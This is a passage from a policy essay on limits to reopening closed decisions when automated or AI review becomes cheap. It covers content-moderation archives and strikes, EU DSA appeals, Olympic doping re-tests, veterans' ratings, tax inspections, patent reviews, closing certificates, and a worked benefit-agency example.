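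Appeals are a poor safeguard for old posts. A user may have abandoned the account, or the notice may go to a university email address she no longer has. Suppose people appeal 10 percent of wrongful removals of recent posts but only 1 percent of those of old posts. If the platform wrongly removed 1,000 posts of each kind, it would receive 100 appeals about recent posts and 10 about old ones. A manager who judged accuracy by the number of appeals would wrongly conclude that the review of old posts had made one-tenth as many mistakes.

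### One wrong entry in a matching bank

A platform can also search for copies of content it has already judged. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps *matching banks*, collections of digital fingerprints of images and videos. When a post matches a fingerprint, the system can delete the post automatically. Meta can apply a bank only to new uploads or also to posts already on the site. This technology does not interpret images the way a language model would.

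Matching banks can spare victims and other users from having to find and report every copy of an image. When an Instagram user reported a sexualized AI image of an Indian public figure, Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then closed the appeal. Meta removed the post only after the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of its decisions, took up the case. It then added the image to a matching bank, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024).

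The matching system applies a mistaken entry as efficiently as a correct one. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, showing three officers beating a person on the ground. A human reviewer wrongly added the cartoon to an image bank meant for criminal organizations, although Meta normally requires two reviewers to agree. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted it, the system found and removed the cartoon. By then the post had received only three views and no reports.

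The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 people appealed removals of the same image and 210 of them won. But each successful appeal restored only that person's copy, and the cartoon stayed in the bank. The removals and successful appeals had alerted Meta's engineers, yet a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Once the Board selected the case, Meta restored the remaining copies and canceled the related strikes and account limits. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

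A bad bank entry is easy to detect because it repeats the same mistake on every copy. Suppose reviewers mistakenly reverse 5 percent of correct removals, and Meta suspends any bank entry when at least three of the first five appeals succeed. If reviewers judge the appeals independently, Meta would suspend a correct entry only about 0.1 percent of the time. It would almost certainly have suspended the cartoon's entry with 210 appeals still to come.

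The Board recommended that Meta reassess entries when many appeals succeed, limit how long that takes, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns of mistaken removals.

### Twitch and the clips from 2017

Outsiders can start an archive search too. Twitch, a live-streaming platform, lets people save recordings of their broadcasts and short clips from them. Until May 2020, its streamers received fewer than 50 copyright notices a year about music, according to Twitch (2020). Then representatives of the major record labels began sending thousands a week, mostly about snippets of songs in years-old clips.

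The record labels used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that shields platforms from liability if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains. No judge has to review the complaint first, and the deadline for suing does not apply to it. Patent Arcade's *Mass DMCA Takedown Requests Issued on Twitch* (2020) reports that Twitch warned in June 2020 of a sudden influx of these complaints about clips from 2017 to 2019. Twitch permanently banned accounts after three copyright strikes, so a streamer could have lost her channel over three clips she had forgotten.

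Twitch deleted the clips but stopped issuing strikes for the bulk notices, because old clips might not reflect how streamers now used music. In October it deleted thousands more clips and recordings. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch apologizes for handling of mass copyright claims*, it emailed the affected streamers but did not identify the videos, so they could not challenge the claims. Twitch gave them three days to clean up what remained, and its only new tool deleted all of a person's clips at once.

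Engadget's *Twitch urges streamers not to use copyrighted music* reports that many streamers deleted years of old broadcasts and clips. Because streaming happens live, these recordings make up most of a streamer's saved work, according to the Free Speech Project's *Twitch strikes new copyright deals with music industry labels*. A streamer with 2,000 clips, 40 of them with music, would have lost 1,960 harmless ones by deleting everything to be safe.

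Most of the flags may well have been right. Twitch found that more than 99 percent of the notices concerned songs that streamers had played in the background, and it told them to stop playing music without permission. But a streamer who did have permission needed to know which clip the claim was about. In November, Twitch apologized for the uninformative emails, the crude tool and the short notice.

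Twitch received another batch in May 2021, with about 1,000 claims from music publishers. It believed the publishers had found the songs with automated tools, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Twitch ‘disappointed’ with music publishing industry*.

### Copyright claims on old photographs

Photographers can use software to search the web for copies of their pictures, including on blogs that nobody has updated for ten years. US copyright owners have three years to sue, but most federal appeals courts apply a discovery rule, under which that period may start only when the owner finds the copying. If a search in 2026 finds a picture in a 2014 blog post, the photographer may therefore have until 2029 to sue.

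In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a copyright owner who sues in time under the discovery rule can recover damages however old the infringement is. The Court assumed that the rule applies to copyright but did not decide whether it does. If the photographer registered the picture early enough, a court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for it without proof of any loss. The blogger may have bought a license from a picture agency that has since closed, and may no longer have the receipt.

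Easier searching could also work against photographers, because a court might find that they should have looked sooner. Michael Grecco is a photographer who often pursues infringers. His company sued a shoe business in October 2021 over pictures that it said had gone online in August 2017 and that it said it had discovered in February 2021. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that such an experienced litigant should have found the pictures earlier. In 2024 a federal appeals court revived it, holding that experience alone does not shorten the time to sue.

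### Strikes that expire and channels that return

Platforms have created their own forms of repose. A *strike* is a recorded violation that can lead to limits on an account or a ban. The terms below come from Meta's *Counting strikes* and from YouTube:

| | Facebook and Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| When a strike expires | After one year | After 90 days |
| Posts too old to earn a strike | Over 90 days old for most violations, over four years for more severe ones | No general age limit |
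| Several violations | May count as one strike if Meta removes the posts together without separate notices | Three strikes within 90 days may end the channel |

Meta's age limit would protect many people in an archive search. It might not have protected the Colombian user, because the bank was for criminal organizations and Meta may consider such a violation severe enough to apply the four-year limit.

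A YouTube strike lasts 90 days from the date it is issued, however old the video is. A creator with no recent violations could therefore lose the channel if a new classifier flagged three old videos in separate weeks, although the first violation usually brings only a warning. Deleting old videos may not prevent this, since YouTube may issue strikes for deleted content. Copyright strikes also expire after 90 days, according to YouTube's *Strikes FAQ*, and the person who made the claim can withdraw it sooner.

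Until 2025, YouTube treated terminations as lifelong and rejected most appeals. In October of that year, it announced that some creators could apply for a new channel one year after a termination. They don't get their subscribers or videos back, but they may re-upload old videos that comply with current rules. People banned for copyright infringement cannot apply, and YouTube still describes the program as a gradual pilot. The old termination stands, so a successful applicant is much like a benefit claimant who wins a new claim without back payments.

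In a newer test, YouTube gives some channels facing termination for spam 30 days to edit or remove the offending videos, Oberoi (2026) reported in October in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*. Creators cannot upload anything during that time, but they can delete every video to unlock the channel immediately and keep its subscribers and its right to earn money. As with Twitch's mass deletion tool, creators who cannot tell which videos are the problem may delete far more than they need to.

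People can hardly contest a ban without knowing the reason for it. According to Notebookcheck (2026), people suspended by Meta have said that it rejected their appeals without naming a specific post. In June 2026 the Oversight Board found that Meta's account suspensions lacked transparency and consistency.

### Six months to complain in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform free of charge for at least six months after it informs them of a removal or suspension. Ana could therefore contest a removal in 2026 of a video from 2017, but she could not use the Act to contest the removal in 2020. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* says that people can also complain if a platform rejected their report of illegal content. Platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means, according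 to a question to the Commission in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026).

By the European Commission's count, users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems under the Digital Services Act, and platforms have reversed about 50 million of them, or 30 percent. The rate appears to be rising. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39 percent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025.

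Users who are still dissatisfied can go to one of eleven certified outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned 74 percent of the decisions in cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

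People who take a dispute this far have usually lost an internal appeal and still think they are right, so the 74 percent figure is not an error rate for all platform decisions. It also leaves out the many cases in which the Centre never saw the post. The Centre asked Google for more than 850 items that were no longer public and received two. In most disputes over account suspensions, platforms could not or would not supply the content, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Missing content matters especially for old penalties, because a reviewer cannot judge a ban without the posts that led to it.

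Platforms can also ignore outside rulings, which are not binding, and nobody has good figures on how often they comply. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found that the system works but has problems, including with compliance, the exchange of case information and fees. On 4 December the Commission asked the public for evidence on how the Act is working, including these disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

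Platforms currently pay the costs of out-of-court disputes even when they win, and users pay nothing. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards the number of disputes over their quality. They cite a laboratory experiment in which outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. Rulings in that experiment were binding, and users paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. The three write from experience with a working group of platforms, which would save money if fewer people complained. A fee would also deter some people with good cases, and AI-written complaints may make the question of who pays more urgent.

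### Which rule should apply to an old post?

The argument for applying today's rule to old posts is that a post can do harm for as long as it stays up. A 2018 video that recommends a useless cancer treatment can mislead a patient in 2026, whatever YouTube allowed when it was uploaded. If platforms judged every post by the rule at the time of upload, they would have to leave up a video posted before a rule was tightened and remove an identical one posted afterward. Removing a post under a new rule resembles stopping a benefit that someone no longer qualifies for, because it changes only what happens from now on.

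A strike is different because it punishes a creator's past choice. Nobody can comply with a rule that doesn't exist yet, and criminal law generally forbids punishing acts that were legal at the time. YouTube made this distinction when it restricted violent gaming videos from 17 November 2025. It said it might remove or age-restrict earlier uploads but promised not to issue strikes for them, according to Social Media Today (2025). In 2020 it went further, applying a new ban on false claims about the US election only to videos uploaded on or after 9 December, according to its list of policy changes. Older videos with the same claims could stay up. This was generous to creators but did little to limit the harm.

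When a platform relaxes a rule, fairness favors applying the new rule to old cases. YouTube judges appeals by the policy in force when it decides them, so a creator can benefit from a milder rule, as defendants can in many criminal courts. But creators have only a year to appeal a termination. A creator banned in 2021 under a COVID-19 rule that YouTube later dropped would have to apply for a new channel, even though the same videos might be acceptable today.

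Removing a video can do harm even without a strike. A creator may lose income from a popular video, and Ana's recordings may be the only public evidence of what the police did at a protest. An age restriction or a warning label would often limit the harm from a video while keeping it available. Where removal is necessary, the platform could tell the owner which video is affected and allow a month to edit it or save a copy. The platform should not wait a month to remove an intimate image posted without consent, because every extra day harms the person in it.

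## Rules for deciding what may be reopened and for closing it again

Strikes against social media accounts expire after a set time, and legislators can set similar limits on reopening government decisions. A limit can depend on the decision's age, how often an authority has already checked it, or how much people have relied on it. Legislators can also regulate the review itself, which matters most for people whose cases were decided too recently for a time limit to protect them.

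### A fixed window: Olympic urine samples

A *fixed window* lets an authority reopen a decision only until it reaches a certain age. Anti-doping officials use one for athletes' urine and blood samples. A negative test normally settles the matter, but a laboratory can store the sample and test it again when better methods are available. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's (WADA) *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), officials must notify the athlete, or reasonably attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation. WADA and the organization that collected a negative sample can order a new test of it, and anyone else needs permission from one of them.

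The International Olympic Committee (IOC) re-tested samples from two Summer Games when the limit was still eight years. The figures come from the IOC (2017) and the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022).

| Games | Samples selected | Violations | Violations per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 1,053 | 65 | 6.2 |
| London 2012 | 2,727 | 73 | 2.7 |

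Athletes lost 31 medals because of the London re-tests. In one early batch of 265 London samples, 8.7 percent tested positive. *The trouble with Ostarine* (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2018) puts the rate for ordinary doping tests at about 1 percent, but officials had picked the stored samples by risk, so the higher rates in the re-tests don't show how common doping was. The share of positives fell as the program widened, which is a good reason to start any re-review with the files most likely to contain errors and to stop when it finds too few.

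Most of the London cases came from a steroid test that did not exist in 2012, but the laboratories used it to look for substances that were already banned by then. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 23*, part of New Zealand's anti-doping rules, likewise subjects an old violation to the rules in force when it occurred, unless a milder rule applies.

A fixed time limit is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it lets some guilty people escape punishment. *Prosecuting historic doping* notes that an athlete has a complete defense after ten years. If a laboratory first becomes able to detect a drug in year eleven, a medalist who used the drug keeps the medal, and the athlete who came fourth never gets one.

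The window also gives officials a reason to wait. The IOC explained that it had little urine from each athlete and preferred to keep most of it until near the eight-year mark, when better tests might exist. That is sensible for urine, because every test uses some up. Reading a file doesn't use it up, so a benefit agency can check it every year and then once more in the last month. The law therefore has to limit repeated checks of files.

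### Protection that grows with time

The VA, the US veterans' department, makes two findings about a disabled veteran. One is *service connection*, meaning that military service caused or worsened the disability. The other is a percentage rating of how severe it is. Each becomes harder to undo with age:

- After five years at the same level, the VA generally needs evidence of lasting improvement to lower a rating.
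- After ten years, it can withdraw service connection only for fraud, or if military records clearly show that the person lacked the required service or type of discharge (eCFR's *§ 3.957 Service connection* (2026)).
- After twenty years, it can lower a rating only for fraud (eCFR's *§ 3.951 Preservation of disability ratings* (2026)).

Suppose a veteran has had a 50 percent rating for a back injury since 2014. In 2026 the VA can no longer decide that a car accident caused the injury, but it can still lower the rating if his back has improved. From 2034 it can't lower the rating even if he recovers completely.

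This fits how people rely on an award better than a single cut-off does, because they rely on it more the longer it lasts. The VA also may not lower a rating merely because it has rewritten the criteria. The same principle could protect people from a newer model that applies the old criteria more strictly.

The drawback is that the VA keeps paying for some honest mistakes. If it wrongly pays a man $500 a month and the award becomes untouchable when he is 55, he will receive another $150,000 by the age of 80. Another veteran with the same medical history, whom the VA correctly refused, gets nothing. An agency short of money might also use a computer to list every award that will turn ten next month, and concentrate its reviews on those people before their awards become untouchable.

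### One inspection per tax year

Since 1921, US law has limited the IRS to one inspection of a taxpayer's books for each tax year. The IRS may inspect them again only if the taxpayer asks, or if it investigates and then notifies the taxpayer in writing that another inspection is necessary. Because the rule limits the number of inspections rather than the time in which they can happen, it protects even someone whose return is only a year old.

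The limit on repeat tax inspections is a weak barrier, because the IRS itself decides whether another inspection is necessary. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the IRS wanted to re-examine records for years that it could reopen only for fraud. The Supreme Court held that the IRS did not need probable cause to suspect fraud, only a legitimate purpose and a request for relevant information it did not already have. Under its own stricter published policy, the IRS generally reopens an examined year against a taxpayer only if there was fraud or similar misconduct, if there was a clear and substantial error, or if not reopening it would be a serious administrative omission.

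The rule has a larger gap for AI review because courts have generally held that the IRS does not conduct a second inspection when it looks again at a return or other information it already holds. The IRS could therefore have a model read the same return fifty times without using up its one inspection. When Congress wrote the rule, the burden of a review came from an agent visiting the taxpayer's office. A modern version would have to count each search of a person's file that can lead to a letter to that person as an inspection.

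An authority that can inspect only once may also inspect more thoroughly and ask for more documents than it needs. The rule also protects the result when the first inspector was careless or corrupt.

### Weight for settled expectations: old patents

A patent is a closed decision that binds other people, because its owner can stop them from using the invention. In the United States, a company can ask the patent office to cancel a patent through *inter partes review*, usually by citing an earlier patent or publication that the examiner missed. Language models are good at finding such documents.

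Until 2025, a patent's age was not an established reason to refuse such a review. On 6 June 2025, Coke Morgan Stewart, then the office's acting director, rejected five petitions by the heart-monitor maker iRhythm against Welch Allyn patents, one of which dated from 2012. IPWatchdog's *Stewart Grants Request to Deny IPR Institution* (2025) reports that several factors favored a review, but that Stewart gave more weight to Welch Allyn's settled expectations and to iRhythm's failure to act sooner. In August, Stewart refused to reconsider. Settled expectations now generally outweigh other factors once a patent is more than six years old, according to IPWatchdog's *Stewart Denies iRhythm’s Bid to Review Decision Scrapping IPRs* (2025).

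This approach is more flexible than a fixed window. Law360's *IPR Decisions Clarify Stewart's Settled Expectations Factor* reports that a challenger may still succeed if the law has changed in a relevant way, or if the owner has never sold, licensed or enforced the invention in the challenger's field. But flexibility makes outcomes harder to predict, and it lets an official decide whose expectations count. In its *Petitioner's Request for Director Review* (2025), iRhythm argued that it had relied on the status quo too. It launched its first monitor in 2012 and kept developing new ones, while Welch Allyn left its patents unused until it sued in 2024. This is a good objection in patent cases, but a benefit award seldom has a second private party who has built a business around it, so this kind of weighing suits benefits better than patents.

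Courts have left the policy in place without approving it. In *In re Cambridge Industries USA Inc* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, refused to intervene over patents that were seven and nine years old. In a companion order (Federal Circuit, 2025), it held that the challengers had no "clear and indisputable right" to the emergency relief they wanted. That standard is much harder to meet than showing that a policy is unlawful. The court rejected a similar request in *In re Google LLC* (2026), and the Supreme Court declined to hear Google's case in October 2026 (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Heeds SG’s Call to Deny Google’s Challenge of PTAB Settled Expectations*).

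The rules may still change. The patent office proposed formal limits on challenges in October 2025 but had not made them final a year later (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). Since 16 November 2026, panels of the office's judges have again decided whether a petition is strong enough for a review (Quinn, 2026, *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*). That change concerns a petition's merits, so it does not by itself remove the weight given to a patent's age.

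No published figures show that AI search is driving patent challenges. Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* reports that petitions fell sharply at the end of 2025, after the patent office made them harder to win. Lawsuits seem a likelier trigger than cheap AI search, because more than 80 percent of these reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the challenger also disputes the patent, according to patent office figures in the Council for Innovation Promotion's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026). The council, which campaigns for stronger patents, also cites the office's finding that 35 percent of petitions target a patent that someone had already challenged. Repeated challenges were therefore common without any proven help from AI.

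### Measuring errors before the review

A rule could require the authority to test its system before a mass re-review, using the kind of sample described earlier, in which humans review cases blind. The authority could go ahead only if the expected gains exceeded the harm. Australia's sample of income-apportionment debts served much the same purpose.

Checking the blind sample also reopens decisions, however, and the people in it have done nothing to prompt a review. Under WADA's rules, if a laboratory analyzes an athlete's sample for research or quality assurance, officials may not use the data to establish a doping violation by that athlete. A benefit agency could likewise pay any arrears it finds in the blind sample but not recover overpayments. If 2 percent of 2,000 sampled people were overpaid, 40 of them would keep the money, which is a small cost for a reliable error rate.

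The authority should then publish the scope of the review, including the look-back window, the rule it will test, the system it will use and the measured share of false flags. The re-review of US immigration approvals had no fixed look-back window. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would document the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system behind an agency's action. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. The proposal would also require new procedure when a model update amounts to changing the rule the model applies.

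Publishing the rules for reopening files can help cheats. The IOC keeps its testing plans secret because athletes who could predict a test could avoid it. The risk is smaller for closed files, since nobody can change what they wrote on a form in 2018, although a fraudster might still destroy papers at home. To limit this risk, an agency could publish the years covered and the rule, but not the exact patterns that raise a flag.

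### From a flag to a letter

An agency that searches for overpayments should search the same files for underpayments. The agency already owes that money and hasn't counted it, though finance ministries will object that the search creates new spending.

An employee should also read the file before the agency writes to anyone, a step that Michigan left out of MiDAS. This reading takes time, and a tired employee may approve what the software suggests. It could also lead the agency to make up its mind before hearing the other side, so the employee's finding should be provisional. The finding should name the suspected error, the page and the legal ground, so that the person affected has a specific claim to answer.

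An agency should not treat a person's failure to produce an old document as proof against them unless it had told them to keep it. Under this rule, Centrelink would have had to ask employers for the figures on missing payslips or drop the case. Some dishonest people would benefit, because they could throw away incriminating papers and say nothing, but the agency could still use any other evidence it had. It could also tell new claimants which papers to keep and for how long, as tax authorities do, and rely on that instruction later.

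### Correcting only the future

An authority can also correct a mistake from the next payment onward without reclaiming earlier overpayments. US veterans' law does this when an award was wrong solely because of the VA's administrative error or error of judgment. The reduction takes effect from the last payment, so it creates no debt.

This is probably the simplest way to share the loss from official error. The public loses what it has already paid, and the person stops receiving income they should not have had. Like the Australian waiver, it also lets wealthy people keep what they were overpaid. Money the agency owes is different, because correcting only future payments would leave the person bearing a loss that somebody else caused.

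### A certificate that closes the file

None of these rules prevents an agency from repeating the whole exercise when a better model comes out, but a *closing certificate* would. After a review, the agency would certify which decision and period it had checked. It could not search that file again for errors whose correction would hurt the person unless it had a new ground, such as evidence of fraud from outside the file. A newer model or a document already in the file would not count as a new ground.

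Similarly, under US tax law, the IRS and a taxpayer can sign a closing agreement that settles a tax year for good, unless there was fraud, official misconduct or a misrepresentation of an important fact. Few taxpayers get one, because both sides have to negotiate it.

A first review that corrects most of the errors makes a second one less useful, which is a good argument for certificates. Suppose one million files contained 20,000 wrong decisions, and the agency found and corrected 18,000 of them. A new model could find half of the remaining 2,000 and wrongly flag only 2 percent of the 980,000 decisions that were originally right, compared with 5 percent for the first model. It would still produce 19,600 false flags for 1,000 real errors, so only about 5 percent of its flags would be correct.

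Anti-doping officials take the opposite approach, since a better test is their main reason to open a stored sample. But the new steroid test, like DNA testing, produced new facts, and rereading the same file seldom does. A newer model may occasionally find a page that all earlier readers missed, and it is a real loss that under a certificate the agency would have to ignore that page if it counted against the person. The certificate should not stop people from using such a page in their own favor, because they did not choose how carefully the agency read their file.

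### What a fair review needs to find in the file

A later review is only as fair as the record it starts from. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may and may not be relied on for, work it out again, and challenge it. The paper derives ten questions from these four uses. The table applies the most relevant questions to the woman whose disability award a model flagged because of page 23, and adds a last row on what the agency told her.

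| What the agency should keep | In her case |
|---|---|
| Every document the clerk had, with a list, so that a reviewer notices a missing page | The employer's letter and the medical reports |
| Why the case was uncertain, and how the clerk settled it | "Employer counted unused holiday; confirmed by phone" |
| The rule, in the version the clerk applied | The 2018 rule on start dates |
| Who or what decided, including any software and its version | A clerk, without software |
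| What the decision does not establish | That she can never work again |
| Where and on what grounds someone can challenge it | The appeal office and the deadline |
| What the agency told her to report and keep | The award letter and its instructions |

The clerk's one-line note would have prevented the false flag. It has to have been written in 2018, because a reviewer can't easily tell an explanation written in 2026 from an excuse. If the clerk had used an AI system, the file should also show what the system displayed and whether the clerk opened the original letter.

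A form with the right boxes does not guarantee useful answers. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act. None listed a way to challenge the decision, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required box for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

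A record can also be complete but false. In an invented example, Brandes rewrote a decision so that a dissenting vote appeared as agreement, and the altered record passed every automated check. To catch such a change, a reviewer needs a document the decision-maker did not write, such as a hospital's own copy of a report.

Spending two extra minutes on good records for each of 500,000 awards would take one clerk more than nine working years. An AI could draft the notes, but it may give a plausible reason that isn't the one the clerk had.

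### Deleting the files

An authority could prevent later AI review by deleting old files. EU data protection law already generally forbids organizations to keep identifiable personal data for longer than they need it, with exceptions for purposes such as public archives. Deleting files protects people more firmly than promising not to review them, because a later government could withdraw the promise.

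But people also need old files to prove that an authority wronged them. In 2010, Britain's Home Office destroyed thousands of landing cards that recorded when migrants from the Caribbean had arrived decades earlier. It later wrongly told many long-settled residents that they had no right to be in the country, in the Windrush scandal. Former staff said they had used the cards to confirm arrival dates. The Home Office replied that a card would not have proved that someone had stayed in Britain since. Proof of an arrival date would still have helped people who had little other evidence.

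If an agency destroys the medical reports and payslips behind a debt but keeps a line in its accounts reading "owes $4,000", the person can no longer contest the debt. An agency that deletes the evidence for a debt should therefore cancel the debt too.

A sealed archive would usually be better. The agency would keep the file but could not search it, and could open it only if a court or an independent official found a valid ground. The person could ask for a copy at any time and use it for a claim. The data could still be stolen, or a later law could allow the agency to open the archive more freely, so the most sensitive papers may still need a deletion date.

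### An agency with 500,000 closed awards

Suppose an agency has 500,000 final benefit awards, of which 200,000 are less than four years old. Legislators could give it these powers:

| What went wrong | Award under four years old | Older award |
|---|---|---|
| The agency paid too little | Correct it and pay all arrears | The same |
| The agency paid too much through its own mistake | Correct future payments, with no debt | Leave it alone |
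| The person made an honest mistake | Correct it and charge the person, with a waiver for hardship | Leave it alone |
| The person committed fraud | Charge the person | The same, on evidence from outside the review |

In the first two rows, the agency would need new evidence or an obvious error to reopen a decision, and a second opinion would not be enough. It could still check whether people's circumstances had changed since the award.

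The agency begins with a blind sample. Staff decide 4,000 files twice, which takes 8,000 hours, and the agency publishes the results. They suggest that 2 percent of awards are too high and 1 percent too low. From the sample, the agency expects the following from a full search:

| Search | Real errors found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments in recent awards | 3,600 | 5,880 | 38% |
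| Underpayments in recent awards | 1,800 | 3,960 | 31% |
| Underpayments in older awards | 2,100 | 11,880 | 15% |

With the amounts in the earlier value formula, 15 percent precision would be too low for a search that creates debts. It is acceptable in the last row because a false flag there does the person almost no harm. The agency does not search older awards for overpayments, since it could not act on most of what it found.

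Checking all 29,220 flags at an hour each takes 20 employees about ten months. The agency sends no letter to anyone outside it about a flag until an employee has found a specific error. Suppose the employees correctly identify all 3,600 overpayments: 2,160 caused by the agency, 1,260 by claimants' honest mistakes, and 180 by fraud. The agency may then charge at most the 1,440 people in the last two groups. It cannot charge those who made honest mistakes for any period after it had the correct information and a reasonable time to act.

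If each error is worth $2,000, the agency pays out $7.8 million in arrears and can claim back at most $2.9 million. Staff time, at $50 an hour, costs about $1.9 million more. Lower future payments would offset some of this, but the review would not pay for itself. It mainly benefits the 3,900 people who had received too little.

The agency must stop the overpayment search early if fewer than 17 percent of the first 1,000 flags it checks are correct. Otherwise it sends no new letters after twelve months and has six more months to finish open cases. It then issues closing certificates for all 500,000 awards, including those it never flagged. Around 1,100 underpaid people will still not have been found, but they can ask for a correction at any time. If older awards are as error-prone as recent ones, about 6,400 overpayments will also remain undiscovered, and the public loses that money unless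 evidence of fraud turns up.

The stopping rule needs to be in a statute, because an agency can change its own policy when its budget gets tight. Legislatures can change statutes too, and during Robodebt Australia abolished its six-year limit on suing for benefit debts. People also need a way to enforce the rule, which the hospital in *Palomar* lacked. A person with a certificate should be able to have the case dismissed before anyone argues about old evidence, such as a payslip from 2018.
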